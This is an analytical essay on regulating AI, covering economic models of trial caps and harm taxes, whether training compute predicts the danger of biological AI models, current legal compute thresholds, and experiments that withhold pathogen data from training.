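*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models one company that has built an AI algorithm and N households that might pay to use it. In the first of two periods, the company can supply everyone or run a trial on a smaller group. In the second, it can supply everyone or withdraw the algorithm. Each user gains a fixed amount, u, but imposes a harm, h, on every household, so n users do a total harm of N × h × n. Nobody knows h in advance, but a trial may reveal it, and a trial with more users is more likely to do so.

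If society expects the harm per user, N × h, to be less than u, the company should supply everyone at once. If society expects it to be more, a small trial may still be worthwhile. The trial itself does more harm than good on average, but it might show that the algorithm is safe enough to release.

The model's central assumption is that the company is more optimistic about the harm than society is, and that each side keeps its initial view. Disagreement this large is realistic. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey in which experts' and forecasters' estimates of the extreme risks from AI differed by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

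This example of the model uses invented numbers. A million people could each gain $10 per period from an algorithm that is either harmless or does $40 of harm per user. Society thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects $20 of harm per user. The company puts the chance of harm at only 10 per cent, so it expects $4. A trial on 500,000 people would certainly reveal whether the algorithm is harmful. A trial on a smaller number of people, n, would reveal this with probability √(n/500,000).

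The best trial for society has 125,000 users. It costs $1.25 million on average, because each user does an expected $10 more harm than good, and it has a 50% chance of revealing whether the algorithm is harmful. Knowing this is worth $5 million, because half the time the algorithm is harmless and a million people gain $10 each. The trial's expected net gain is therefore $1.25 million. Without regulation, a company that bears none of the harm would skip the trial and supply everyone.

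### Taxes after harm and taxes before it

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that if a company and society have the same beliefs, the government can reach the best outcome by waiting to see what harm occurs and then taxing the company by the full amount. In the example, a company with society's beliefs would expect to pay $20 per user and would choose a trial of 125,000 people.

The optimistic company expects to pay only $4 per user, leaving a profit of $6, so it supplies everyone immediately. By society's estimates, the first period then brings a loss of $10 million, and the resulting knowledge makes up only half of it. The tax is set correctly, but it doesn't deter the company because the company underestimates how much it will pay.

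The government could instead charge for expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. The company then pays $20 per user during the first period, whatever it believes, which gives it a reason to start with a trial. But it is still too optimistic. It thinks the trial has a 90 per cent chance of showing that the algorithm is harmless, so it values the information at $9 million instead of $5 million. It chooses a trial of 405,000 people, and the expected net gain to society falls from $1.25 million to $450,000.

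An extra charge can correct this. In the example it comes to $2 million for a trial of 125,000, on top of the $2.5 million for expected harm. The extra charge has to match the company's optimism, so a company that shared society's view should pay none of it. If the tax office asks companies what they believe, optimistic companies can save money by claiming to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that advance taxes reach the best outcome only if the regulator can observe developers' beliefs.

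If it can't, the best it can do with an ordinary tax is to choose one rate for all companies, as the table shows.

| Rule during the first period | Users supplied by the optimistic company | Users supplied by a company that shares society's view |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tax on realised harm | 1,000,000 | 125,000 |
| Advance tax of $20 per user | 405,000 | 125,000 |
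| Advance tax of $28 per user | 125,000 | about 39,000 |
| Limit of 125,000 users | 125,000 | 125,000 |

The last row is the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. If the risk is high enough to justify a trial, the regulator caps its size, and after the trial it either approves full release or orders the company to withdraw. Every company in the model wants to supply at least as many people as the cap allows, so they all choose the same trial size and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. (A tax that confiscated a company's revenue unless it chose exactly this size would have the same effect.)

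This argument against taxes differs from Weitzman's, which depended on how steeply costs and benefits change. The model leaves out the main advantage of a tax, which is that it lets the regulator rely on the developer's private knowledge of what the algorithm is worth to users. In the model, the regulator already knows that value. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on realised harm perform well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is small and the government can collect the money.

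The result also depends on measuring welfare using the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic company is right, a cap delays a harmless product, and the regulator may never approve it because a trial of 125,000 people reveals nothing half the time.

### Releases that cannot be undone

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a trial meant to reveal risks before wider use. A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it after a bad trial, but a laboratory that has posted a biological model's parameters online cannot.

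The model covers irreversible release as a special case. The regulator then has no later decision that a trial could improve, so it should permit the algorithm if its expected benefits are at least as great as its expected harm, and forbid it otherwise. In the example, the regulator would forbid the algorithm because each user gains $10 and does an expected $20 of harm.

Advance taxes failed in the model because the optimistic company ran too large a trial. If a release cannot be reversed, there is no reason to run a trial, so this objection disappears. A company that must pay $20 per user before release, and can charge users only $10, will stay out of the market however safe it thinks the algorithm is. If the expected harm, and therefore the tax, were $5 per user, the company would pay it and release. The regulator would make the same decisions by permitting or forbidding release. Disagreement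 about harm is therefore a strong argument against waiting to tax the damage from an irreversible release, but it gives little reason to prefer a licence to a tax collected in advance.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) divides the danger from frontier AI into two parts. One comes from advancing to a stronger model, and the other builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in use. A pause in research stops only the first. For a downloadable biological model, the monthly danger continues even if the laboratory that made it closes, which helps explain why irreversibility matters. The policies Gan compares are rules that divide a company's computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research, and a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. The rules would do little about low-compute models, and the ceiling requires outside assessors who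 can measure the risk.

### A developer that cannot pay

In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues add limited liability, meaning that a company's tax in each period cannot exceed its revenue for that period. They assume that everyone has the same beliefs, to separate the effects of limited liability from those of disagreement.

In the example, the company earns $10 per user. If the algorithm turns out to do $40 of harm per user, a tax on realised harm can collect only the $10. The company's expected tax is therefore $5 per user instead of $20, so it expects a profit and supplies everyone.

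A tax on expected harm works better. The company can't pay the full charge of $20 here either, but the government takes the entire $10 whether or not the harm occurs, so the company can't profit from releasing an algorithm that society expects to do more harm than good. This leads to the right decision in the second period, but the trial in the first period is still too large, because the company gains information by adding users and loses nothing. The cap followed by approval gives the right result in both periods.

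The advantage of the advance tax depends on revenue, so it disappears for a university group that gives its model away. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that a developer with nothing to gain won't release its model, but academics may gain a publication and a reputation. The tax would affect such a group only if the government banned release until someone paid it in full, which would require the same power to stop a release as enforcing a licence.

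### Models in which taxes do better

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more favourable to taxes. (Gans and Gan are different economists.) In this model, scientists choose which of two technologies to improve, and firms in many industries choose which to adopt. Either technology may prove harmful, and people learn about the harm mainly through use. Under an assumption about how research effort turns into discoveries, a tax equal to the expected harm in each industry leads both scientists and firms to the best choices.

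Two differences from the previous model explain this. Everyone in Gans's model assigns the same probability to harm, so there is no optimist whose beliefs the government needs to know. The government also sets the tax at the start of the last period, when there are no later decisions that more learning could improve. The tax therefore never has to produce a trial of the right size, which advance taxes failed to do in the earlier model.

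Gans then adds practical constraints. The government can act only against a technology already known to be harmful, and nobody can pay more in damages than the technology is worth to its makers and users. Under these constraints, liability for actual harm is at least as good as a tax, which is at least as good as a ban on adoption, which is better than a ban on research.

Another invented example shows why liability does better than a tax. Technology A is worth $20 to a firm and certainly does $15 of harm, for a net benefit of $5. Technology B is worth $9 and has an even chance of doing $14 of harm, for an expected net benefit of $2. If the government can tax only A, the firm keeps $5 from A or $9 from B, so it chooses B. If the firm is liable for either, it still keeps $5 from A, but it has an even chance of losing the full $9 from B. B is then worth an expected $4.50 to the firm, so it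 chooses A.

This need not contradict the finding that limited liability favours a tax paid in advance. Gans assumes that harm is less than twice the value of a basic version of the technology, so even a developer with limited means can pay for more than half of the harm. If a disaster cost $1 trillion, a laboratory with $10 million could pay for only 0.001 per cent of it. Gans's tax is also at a disadvantage because it cannot begin until someone has shown that the technology is harmful, which for a downloadable biological model would be after the dangerous release.

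Raising the harm also changes the ranking. Gans argues against bans partly because further research may improve a harmful technology until its benefits exceed the damage. When the harm is more than twice the value of a basic version, even the improved technology isn't worth adopting if it proves harmful, which Gans says strengthens the case for prohibition.

Payment schemes not covered by either model might still work when differing beliefs cause ordinary taxes to fail. In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) design transfers that make use of disagreement and do not require anyone to disclose private information. Each participant's payment depends on how far its activity departs from the market average and on a publicly observable outcome for the whole market. But such a scheme would be hard to run for pandemics, where the outcome that matters may occur once or never,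 and where the developers could not pay if it did.

### Waiting, and holding back the dangerous sectors

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors already using the technology will be unable to stop. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one, so it is better to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add the others gradually. In an illustration with a 20 per cent initial chance of a disaster, full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because the possible damage grows with its capabilities.

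Companies adopt too soon because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this in a given sector is:

tax = P × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q / (ρ − g)

P is the current probability that there will ever be a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if one is going to happen, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. δ is the damage to society and γ is the part that the company bears, both measured relative to Q, the quality of the technology. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate, converts a stream of growing future damages into their value today.

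In the slower-growth version of their illustration, P is 0.2, λ is 0.05, η is 0.5, ρ is 0.04 and g is 0.026. They also consider a case in which γ is the square root of δ. A sector should then pay an initial tax of about 21 per cent of its output if the damage would be twice its output, and about 99 per cent if the damage would be five times its output.

A single tax rate for all sectors can't generally replace these separate taxes, because it leaves the order of adoption unchanged. Suppose adoption in one sector could cause damage of 5, with its companies bearing 1, and adoption in another could cause damage of 2, with its companies bearing 1.5. The first sector should adopt later, but under any uniform tax it adopts earlier because its companies have less to lose.

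If a separate tax for each sector is impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman show that the government can improve on no regulation by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free. Officials need to know which sectors are most dangerous, but not the exact damage in each one. Combining this restriction with a uniform tax is better than either alone. The closest equivalent in AI would be a compute tax on all developers together with a temporary restriction on models trained on pathogen data.

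The case for waiting depends on learning from years without a disaster. In the illustration, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will eventually happen, and if it does, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8 per cent. If the average were 1,000 years, the probability would still be 19.7 per cent after the same period. Officials would then know hardly more when a temporary ban on pathogen models expired than when it began, unless they had learned something from laboratory tests.

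Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator who doesn't know what a developer is learning about a technology as it works. In their model, the rule that performs best in the worst case is a fixed fee for entering the field, no further tax as development proceeds, and a hard limit at which the developer must stop. Because the fee doesn't rise with further work, a developer that discovers a serious danger is as free to stop as it would be without the fee.

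A tax that rises steadily with the amount of development can fail disastrously in this model. In the worst case, each month without bad news makes the developer just optimistic enough to continue, although a regulator with the same information would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this kind of learning natural when harms are "lumpy and extreme", such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology. The result holds even if the developer and regulator start with the same beliefs, but it depends on judging rules by their worst case. If the regulator also learns, the best limit changes with its estimate of the danger.

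### When one user is enough

Guerreiro and colleagues' main model fits harms that accumulate with use, such as fraud or political polarisation. The risk from a tool that could help someone design a virus depends much less on the number of ordinary users than on whether one particular person or group has it.

The assumption that harm grows with the number of users is still roughly right for small trials if malicious users are rare and scattered at random. Suppose one user in a million is malicious. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, and a trial with 20,000 about 2 per cent. But a state weapons programme would seek out the tool deliberately, and once the parameters were public, it could get them however many other users the tool had.

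Because misuse is rare, a trial also gives regulators almost no new evidence on whether to approve a model. Suppose society thinks there is an even chance that a model would enable a malicious user to cause a disaster, and 10,000 people use it without incident. A dangerous model would pass this trial about 99 per cent of the time, so the probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 50 per cent to about 49.7 per cent. Screening the participants makes the trial safer but even less informative, because it removes the people who might misuse the model.

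Expert testing is more promising. Guerreiro and colleagues mention red-teaming, in which specialists deliberately look for dangerous uses, but they model only trials with ordinary users. Their equations include a limiting case in which even a tiny trial reveals the harm, which fairly describes a good test inside a secure laboratory. In that case, the optimistic company and the regulator both want a trial with almost no users, so an advance tax based on the test result performs as well as an approval rule. The tax and the approval rule would both depend on whether specialists can measure how much a biological model would help an attacker.

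## Does training compute track danger in biological models?

Nobody has published measurements of how much most biological models would help an attacker. Researchers have instead catalogued the models that laboratories release, recording who made each one, what data it was trained on, whether it has safeguards and sometimes how much compute it took to train. The catalogues show roughly how much compute these models use. They contain much less evidence for the assumption behind a compute tax, that models trained with more compute are more dangerous.

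### What the catalogues record

*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes Epoch AI's catalogue of more than 360 biological models, chosen mainly for their capability, size or scientific influence. Training compute grew quickly between 2017 and 2021 and more slowly afterwards. Fewer than 3 per cent of the models had any safeguard against misuse, such as filtered training data or restricted access, although the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

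A larger survey from 2026, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Epoch AI used language models to search about 34,000 papers and extract the details, and staff checked 72 notable models and every reported safeguard by hand. The survey found safeguards on 3.2 per cent of the models, and more than half of those were frontier language models. Excluding frontier language models, the share was 1.4 per cent. Universities produced most of the models surveyed, but the survey relies on published papers and so misses much of what drug companies build internally.

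Epoch AI could estimate training compute for only a small subset of the biological models it surveyed. The estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, a ten-million-fold difference. Even the largest of these models used only about a hundredth of the compute that a frontier model takes. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, training compute for leading biological models is growing two- to fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest runs would grow from around 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP in three to seven years.

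Many developers also avoid most of the cost of training. About one in five models in the 2026 survey is fine-tuned, meaning that its developer trained an existing model a little further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Fifty-eight of them build on ESM-2, a family of protein models. A tax on the developer's own compute would add almost nothing for this further training, even if that training added the dangerous ability. Taxing the original model's compute as well would raise the bill, but by the same amount whether the fine-tuned model designs industrial enzymes or predicts how a virus mutates.

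RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to rate the danger directly. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how they sorted 1,131 tools into eight categories, such as viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties, and picked 57 of the most advanced for assessment. They scored each one on the abilities that someone could misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the scores. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as red, for high concern, 15 as amber, for follow-up case by case, and 29 as needing no immediate action. Several of the red tools can do things like predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

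More than 60 per cent of the 13 red tools, or at least eight, are open source. This is partly because availability counts towards the score, so a tool that anyone can download ranks above an equally capable private one. The finalists came from 24 countries, and most had appeared in the 18 months before the research. Chan and colleagues cite a similar count, in which developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

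Anyone with the index's ratings and the training compute of the 57 tools could in principle check whether compute tracks danger, but RAND and its partner have published no such comparison. Outsiders can't make it either, because the index doesn't disclose which tools were finalists, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. An obvious reason to withhold the names is that a public list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them. Zakaria's only claim about compute is that many tools need modest amounts of it and so escape controls designed for frontier models.

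### Where the legal thresholds fall

In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead counted three models in 2024 that had been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. President Biden's executive order set that threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences, so it probably would not have covered Galactica, which Meta trained mostly on scientific papers.

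By 2026, at least one more model belonged on the list, the Arc Institute's genome model Evo 2. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its training compute was about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, estimated with the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each unit of data. The list therefore includes at least four models, three of them trained mainly on biological sequences, out of well over a thousand in the field.

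A compute threshold can separate versions of the same model, as ESM3 shows. EvolutionaryScale made three versions, the largest of which has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. (*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* mistakenly gives this figure for the smallest version.) The smallest has 1.4 billion parameters, a seventieth as many, so training it on the same data would have taken roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The order's threshold would have covered the largest version, which users can reach only through a filtered online service, but not the smallest, which anyone can download. That may have been the right result in this case, because EvolutionaryScale removed some viral and other pathogen sequences from the small model's training data and expected the large one to do better on hard tasks. But a less careful developer could release an equally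 small model trained on unfiltered data and stay below the threshold.

The rules now in force reach even fewer biological models.

| Rule | Training compute | Further condition | Biological models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, revoked in January 2025 | 10^23 FLOP | Trained primarily on biological sequences | xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 (largest version), Evo 2 |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Generates language, or makes images or video from text | None clearly |
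| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Must first count as general-purpose | None |
| California and New York frontier AI laws | 10^26 FLOP | Varies | None |

Europe's rules for general-purpose AI are hard to apply to biological models, more because of what the models generate than because of how much compute they use. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission looks for models that were trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, can generate language or turn text into images or video, and can perform a wide range of tasks competently. ESM3's largest version exceeds the compute threshold by a factor of ten, but it generates proteins. The guidelines also list models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the definition of general-purpose AI.

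Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, suggests two ways to close the gap without new legislation. The Commission could declare that protein and DNA sequences count as language, or use a clause in the guidelines that treats a model as general-purpose without the usual features if it "displays significant generality". The second route seems more natural, since ESM3 can predict structures, annotate functions and design new proteins. Once a model counts as general-purpose, the Commission can designate it as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Act's criteria for doing so mention biological sequences. European law can thus already regulate a dangerous model based on its abilities, but only if the model meets the definition of general-purpose AI.

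### What compute buys in biology

More training compute predictably makes language models more capable. Halstead considers it an open question whether the same is true of biological tools, and expects the relationship to be less reliable because the tools differ so much from each other. A model that predicts protein shapes and one that predicts drug resistance in viruses may learn different things from the same amount of compute.

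In its survey, Epoch AI writes that compute "does not appear to be the primary bottleneck" in biology. It says data availability and quality seem to limit progress more, and that compute might matter even less for the capabilities relevant to misuse. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* also reports only modest or inconsistent gains from scale. Evo 2 is among the largest biological models ever trained, but GovAI says other public models already outperform it.

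Epoch AI reports that the leading protein language models, which generate new sequences, take about ten times as much compute to train as specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predict particular properties. A tax per FLOP would therefore charge developers of protein language models about ten times as much, although no published evidence suggests that these models are ten times as dangerous.

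Training compute probably still gives officials some information about a model's danger. Laboratories wouldn't pay for a run of 10^24 FLOP if they expected no benefit from it, and Evo 2 is one of the two models that researchers used to write working virus genomes. The correlation between compute and danger is probably positive but weak. We don't know its exact strength or whether it holds among the few models that matter most.

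### Reading a weak correlation

Economists can estimate how well a tax performs when the thing it taxes is only weakly correlated with the harm. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to calculate how much a government loses by taxing that thing instead of the harm itself.

Suppose a release of a certain kind of model does expected harm h, and the government charges a tax t. The error is e = t − h. If each extra dollar of tax reduces the number of releases by d, then an error of e moves releases away from the best number by d × e. The first of these mistaken releases (or mistaken cancellations) costs society almost nothing and the last costs e, so the average cost is half of e. Adding up over all kinds of model gives:

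loss = ½ × d × (sum of e²)

Now suppose the tax has to be a straight-line function of compute, t = a + b × compute. The government does best by choosing a and b to make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Statisticians do exactly this when they fit a line through a scatter of points by ordinary regression, so the best compute-based tax is the regression line of harm on compute. The usual measure of how well such a line fits, R², runs from 0 for no fit to 1 for a perfect one:

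R² = 1 − (sum of e²) / (sum of squared differences between h and average harm)

The denominator is the sum of squared errors under a uniform tax equal to average harm. Taxing each kind of model at its true harm would give the largest possible improvement over that uniform tax. R² is therefore the share of this improvement that a compute-based tax achieves.

An invented example has four kinds of biological model, each made by many laboratories.

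| Kind of model | Training compute (FLOP) | Expected harm per release | Best compute-based tax | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme design | 1 × 10^22 | $2 million | $3.5 million | +$1.5 million |
| Viral mutation prediction | 2 × 10^22 | $9 million | $4.5 million | −$4.5 million |
| Crop protein design | 3 × 10^22 | $1 million | $5.5 million | +$4.5 million |
| Viral genome design | 4 × 10^22 | $8 million | $6.5 million | −$1.5 million |

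Harm rises with compute here by an average of $1 million for each extra 10^22 FLOP, so the best compute-based tax is $2.5 million plus $1 million per 10^22 FLOP. But its squared errors add up to 45, compared with 50 for a uniform tax of $5 million, so R² is only 0.1. If each extra $1 million of tax prevents one release a year of each kind, the uniform tax costs society $25 million a year compared with the ideal, and the compute-based tax costs $22.5 million. Under the compute-based tax, the crop laboratories pay more than five times the harm they do, while the laboratories predicting viral mutations pay half the harm they do.

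A tax with two rates does far better in this example. If officials charge $8.5 million for each of the two viral models and $1.5 million for each of the other two, every error is $500,000, R² is 0.98 and the loss falls to $500,000 a year. The example is designed to favour this tax, since the dangerous models are exactly the viral ones. Still, it shows that a low R² for compute is an objection only to taxing compute, not to taxes with a different base.

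Even when R² is low, a tax can also be much better than no tax. With no tax, the loss in the example is $75 million a year. The uniform charge on all four kinds of model removes $50 million of it, and linking the charge to compute removes another $2.5 million, so nearly all the benefit comes from making developers of biological models pay something. A simple charge per FLOP, with no fixed amount, would do slightly worse than the tax in the table. Even at its best rate, $1.83 million per 10^22 FLOP, it would leave a loss of about $24.6 million, and the developer of a frontier model of 10^26 FLOP would owe over $18 billion.

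Jacobsen and colleagues applied the method to American fuel-economy rules, which in effect tax cars according to how much fuel they burn per mile. A car's lifetime emissions also depend on how far people drive it over its life, which varies a great deal between car models. Fuel economy alone predicted lifetime emissions with an R² of 0.29, so rules that ignore how long cars last achieve between a quarter and a third of the available benefit. But in another of their cases, regulators using an older, less accurate fuel test still got more than 95 per cent of the benefit. A proxy can work very well if its errors are small and random. Compute is probably closer to the first case, because it leaves out things that plausibly matter a great deal, such as whether a model was trained on pathogen data.

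The result depends on assumptions that biological models may not meet. The harm from each release must stay the same whatever the tax. That assumption fails if attackers need several tools together or if the first release of an ability causes most of the harm. Demand must respond roughly linearly to the tax, but a university group with no revenue might simply stop. The errors in the tax must also be unrelated to how strongly developers respond to it. Otherwise, the government should fit the line with more weight on the kinds of model whose developers respond most.

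Last, Jacobsen and colleagues assume that close substitutes have errors no more alike than other pairs do. If laboratories instead switch mainly between viral models that are undertaxed by similar amounts, switching does little extra harm, and R² understates how well the compute tax performs. If they switch mainly between models of similar size, R² overstates the tax's performance.

Even if RAND allowed a regression on its ratings, the result would not give a clear answer. Random mistakes in the experts' ratings of harm would lower R² even if the true relationship were strong. The 57 finalists are also the most advanced tools in their categories, and leaving out the weak and harmless ones could hide a relationship that holds across biological tools as a whole. The finalists would still be the right sample for a government that intends to tax only advanced tools.

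### How strong is the evidence of danger?

A more basic objection is that these models may not be dangerous enough to need a tax or any other special rule. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published research and concluded that neither chatbots nor biological tools posed an immediate risk.

Peppin and colleagues found that an early, much-discussed study had students plan an attack with a chatbot's help but had no comparison group using only the internet. Two later studies, with 45 and 100 participants, included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant advantage for chatbot users. Peppin and colleagues found no comparable trials of biological tools. They point instead to the tools' weaknesses in ordinary research. For example, AlphaFold's predicted structures worked less well than laboratory-measured ones as targets in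 drug design. They also stress that an attacker with a design must still obtain materials, make the organism, test it and spread it, and that few people have the skills.

How reassuring this last point is depends on how the steps of an attack combine. *The Case for ESM3* breaks an attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier, though it says this judgement is subjective. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of completing each step, and so about a 0.8 per cent chance of completing all seven. If a tool raises four of those chances from 50 to 60 per cent, the overall chance doubles to 1.6 per cent. But if one of the other steps is almost impossible, the overall chance stays close to zero even after doubling. Peppin and colleagues think the physical steps are this hard for most people. They are less hard for a state laboratory, and Halstead notes that thousands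 of people can already build viruses from scratch without AI.

The US National Academies took a position between these positions. Their 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, found that AI tools could design single molecules, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. It explains that data matter so much to such tools because nobody knows the underlying rules of most biology, so a model has to learn patterns from large datasets, whereas a chess program can improve just by playing against itself. The genomes written with Evo and Evo 2 soon made the finding on viruses out of date, at least for viruses that infect bacteria.

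*From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026), by three scientists, two of them on the Academies' staff, revisits the report. It uses the report's term "capability uplift" for what AI adds to the risk beyond what people could do anyway, and describes the report's "if-then" approach, under which governments watch for signs of a new capability and respond when one appears. This would tie the response to what models can do, so a low-compute model would get the same attention as a large one with the same abilities.

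The most rigorous recent experiment, a randomised trial of 153 novices, provides little evidence either way about biological models. It tested general-purpose chatbots rather than biological design tools, and novices aren't the people most likely to misuse those tools. Halstead thinks novices would struggle to use them at all because they lack both the biology and the programming skills. Like Moulange and colleagues, Halstead worries more about what skilled people could design with them.

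A trial with skilled users would be very hard to run because testing whether a model can design a worse virus means designing one and perhaps making it. This creates a new hazard, unlike testing whether a chatbot repeats known facts. Halstead therefore recommended that governments assess tools from published papers, which is close to what RAND and its partner later did. This method is safe, but it produces expert ratings, which can't show whether a tool rated red raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million or one in a thousand.

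The sceptics are right that nobody has shown a biological model to add much risk, but much of their reassuring evidence is old or concerns chatbots. NTI, an American security organisation, found "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools in its spring 2026 scan. Peppin and colleagues themselves advise governments to focus on models built for biology instead of all general-purpose AI. The RAND ratings suggest that any danger is concentrated in a subset of biological tools, since about half of even the advanced ones raised no immediate concern. If so, a tax on every biological model would fall mostly on harmless work.

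### General-purpose models that design proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Until recently, policymakers could assume that only narrow models designed proteins.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the laboratory results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their target, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a leading narrow model for protein design, reported a success rate of 19 per cent, but that was a separate experiment,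 so the two rates may not be strictly comparable.

In the second experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned sequences for known structures. They rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound to their targets. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound. On MotifBench, a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a required structural feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but a newer internal model succeeded with 43.7 per cent of its designs, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion.

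The results improve the case for compute as a tax base, although attaching a small protein to a target is far from designing a pathogen, and narrow models still did part of the work in the first experiment. GPT-6 is the sort of model legislators had in mind when they set thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, and a compute tax would fall heavily on it. If the most dangerous biological abilities move into frontier models, compute will track danger better than it does today.

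But frontier models can also help people build narrow biological models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an earlier OpenAI model for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and found that the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects that such systems may increasingly be able to use public papers, data and software to approximate restricted tools. A compute tax would charge the frontier developer once, for the original training run, and would charge almost nothing for each small biological model its customers built.

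## Experiments on withholding hazardous training data

A developer needs both compute and data to train a model, so a government could restrict either. The few chips that a small biological model needs can be used for any purpose, whereas data are more specific. If a model can predict how a virus mutates only after training on viruses, restricting access to viral data would affect that model but not enzyme designers, however much compute either uses.

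Withholding a dataset works only if the dangerous ability depends on it, officials can identify it in advance, and nobody can easily get the same data elsewhere. Developers have tested the first condition by leaving data out of training and measuring what the resulting model does worse.

### Protein and genome models trained without viruses

The clearest comparison comes from the smallest version of ESM3. EvolutionaryScale removed 10.6 million protein sequences from the model's training data. Most came from viruses, and others from organisms and toxins on a US government list of dangerous agents. The company also trained a model of the same size, with the same compute, on the unfiltered data.

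It then tested both models on 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how single mutations change what a protein does. Of these sets, 28 covered viral proteins. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured effects, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A separate test scored predictions of the shapes of viral proteins, where 1 is also the best possible score.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
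|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations in viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations in other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Shapes of viral proteins | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The filter lowered the model's score on viral mutations by about two fifths and barely changed its score on other proteins. A compute tax would have been the same for the filtered and unfiltered models.

But the unfiltered model already performed poorly on viruses, so the experiment is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a much stronger one. An older statistical method also predicted viral mutations better than the filtered model did. Filtering hardly affected predictions of the shapes of viral proteins, perhaps because they fold according to the same physics as other proteins. Some abilities within virology therefore depend on viral data much more than others.

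The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that Evo 2 was consequently bad at predicting which genetic changes help or harm viruses that infect people. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that the model produced only random DNA when asked to write genomes for such viruses. The developers did not exclude viruses that infect bacteria, and researchers have since used the Evo models to write working genomes for those viruses.

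Bloomfield and colleagues also report that further training on public data can restore some of the ability lost by withholding data. Leaving data out of training therefore offers limited protection while the same data remain free to download.

### Filtering the text that a language model reads

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment on language models. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text, and for others they first removed documents that used terms common in research on dangerous pathogens.

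The stricter filter removed any document with at least two such terms, which came to 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training set and 9.36 per cent of those in a smaller, more specialised set used at the end of training. A less strict version used a small AI model to re-examine the flagged documents in the final set and keep the harmless ones, which cut the share removed from that set to 4.96 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

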